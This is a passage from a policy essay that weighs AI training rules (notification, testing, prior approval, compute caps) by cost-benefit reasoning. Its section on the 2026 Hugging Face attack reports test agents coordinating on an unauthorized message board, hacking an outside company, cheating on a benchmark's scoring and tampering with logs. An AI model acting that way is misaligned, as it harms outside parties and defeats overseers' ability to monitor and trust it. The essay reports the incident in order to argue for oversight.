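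The model also concerns spending to reduce risk, such as funding for safety research, and a training rule is a different way to reduce risk. A high willingness to pay for safety doesn't justify a rule that fails to improve safety, but it does show that a strict rule can pass a cost-benefit test even without counting the benefits to future generations.

Jones has also modeled the opposite decision, how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. In slides from November 2025, he assumes AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who are only mildly averse to risk would accept up to a 33 percent chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2 percent at most, since extra income matters less to someone who is already rich. But if AI also halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, even they would accept about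 25 percent, because they care about their total risk of dying, whether from disease or from AI.

That result implies that delay would lead to preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so halving the death rate would save 30 million a year. With 8 billion people alive, postponing such an improvement by one year would lead to more deaths than it prevented unless the delay cut the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. This estimate overstates the harm from most rules, because delaying one training run would postpone medical progress by much less than a year. It also leaves out people not yet born and counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 20. But a worldwide halt lasting decades could cause loss of life on this scale if the optimists about AI medicine are right.

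### Learning before or after adoption

Delay is more valuable if society uses the time to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a productive but possibly harmful technology one sector at a time while learning how dangerous it is. In their model, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

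In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt AI too quickly when they don't bear all the damage they cause. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but they find that it is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they would combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors. For example, a government might let AI write advertisements before letting it run a power grid.

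Gans disagrees about how society learns of AI's harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that if society discovers these harms mainly by using AI, it should generally adopt AI faster, so that the harms appear and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can later reverse it. For example, lawyers learned that chatbots invent court cases when some lawyers submitted invented cases to judges, and courts could correct the damage.

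Learning by use is a poor way to discover whether a model can cause a catastrophe, because people might not survive it. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions fit that danger better, provided that researchers can learn something while adoption is slow. Testing before release is a compromise, because it provides experience with a model while fewer people depend on it. But all three economists study adoption, which comes after training, so their results apply directly to rules about release and use. The results support a training rule only if training or testing a model is itself dangerous.

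### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can run programs and take other actions on a computer without a person directing each step. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. METR, the research organization that led the investigation, counted about 1,200 agents. They should have been isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

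The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Within four hours, they developed a way to cheat on any of its tasks, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

AI agents have acted together against their developer's wishes and harmed an outside company, so this danger is not purely hypothetical under the test in *Pfizer*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the attack was not an isolated event at one company. "Speculative fiction", as the industry group Chamber of Progress called fears of runaway machines during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, is no longer a reasonable description of this danger.

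These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were apparently trying to get a better score, and humans found out and stopped them. To cause extinction, a model would also need a way to kill billions of people and to keep control while they resisted. No one can calculate the probability of that from these incidents, because researchers don't know how many comparable test runs passed without trouble. Even if they knew the exact rate of escapes, they wouldn't know how often an escape leads to catastrophe.

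The investigation also had limits. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report. They state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and suggested that the law require independent investigations of serious incidents, like those of plane crashes. METR itself wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, to let outsiders investigate the worst ones.

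The attack took place during a test inside the company, so a rule that applied only when OpenAI sold a model would have taken effect too late. The attack also complicates the case for compulsory testing, because tests that reveal dangerous hacking skills give a model an opportunity to use them. A testing duty therefore needs to include secure isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI's response is some evidence of how much delay burdens a developer. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said it had paused some training for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on September 3, so a leading developer could evidently pause some training for a few weeks without abandoning a major release. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again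 and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses can't show what a compulsory or longer one would cost. OpenAI chose which work to stop and when, and its competitors were free to continue. A company also gains from fixing a fault that could damage its own systems and reputation, so it may accept a delay to fix one but oppose a delay that a regulator imposes on a model with no known fault.

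### Which rules the evidence supports

Jones's value for a life gives a rough way to compare the rules. At $10 million per life, a rule that costs each person $1 a year is worth having if it cuts that person's yearly risk of death by one in 10 million. The costs in the table are invented, except for the cap's, which is 1 percent of American output per person.

| Rule | Yearly cost per American | Cut in yearly risk needed to justify it |
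|---|---|---|
| Notification and incident reports | 1 cent | 1 in 1 billion |
| Testing in secure conditions | $1 | 1 in 10 million |
| Prior approval | $30 | About 1 in 330,000 |
| Compute cap | $850 | About 1 in 12,000 |

Notification needs to reduce risk so little to be justified that the case for it hardly depends on the probability of catastrophe. Even if the yearly risk of extinction is only one in 100,000, removing a ten-thousandth of that risk would be enough. Officials would have to read the reports. Judging by the incidents of 2026, they could then use the information to warn companies of possible attacks by agents, find out whether the same failure had occurred elsewhere, and decide which future training runs to examine.

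The case for testing also holds if the estimated risk is low. At a risk of one in 100,000 a year, testing would have to remove 1 percent of the danger to justify its cost. Nobody has measured whether it does, but tests have already revealed serious failures, and ordinary harms such as hacking are another reason to test. Castro and McLaughlin's objections would still affect how a government designed the duty to test. For example, it could exempt models clearly less capable than ones already in wide use.

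Prior approval is harder to justify without taking a position on how probable the harm is. To be justified, it would have to remove 30 percent of a yearly risk of one in 100,000, but only 0.3 percent of a yearly risk of one in 1,000. It also needs officials who can tell a safe run from a dangerous one, and today's tests are of limited use before training begins. The evidence is better for a narrower power to halt training after a serious incident until someone has found the cause. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a short halt is practical, and officials would use the power only when they had a particular failure to investigate.

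The case for a cap depends the most on disputed figures. Someone who puts the yearly risk at one in 1,000, or roughly 1 percent over a decade, should accept the cap in the table if it removes about a twelfth of that risk. Someone who puts it at one in 100,000 should reject the cap even if it would remove all the risk. The assumed cost may also be far too low. If AI would otherwise raise growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, as in Jones's slides, the cap would leave people with almost a third less income after five years than they could have had. Scher and colleagues would reply that this growth is worthless if humanity goes extinct, and at the probabilities they have in mind, they would be right. The attack on Hugging Face gives them a better argument than they had in 2025 for taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish those probabilities.
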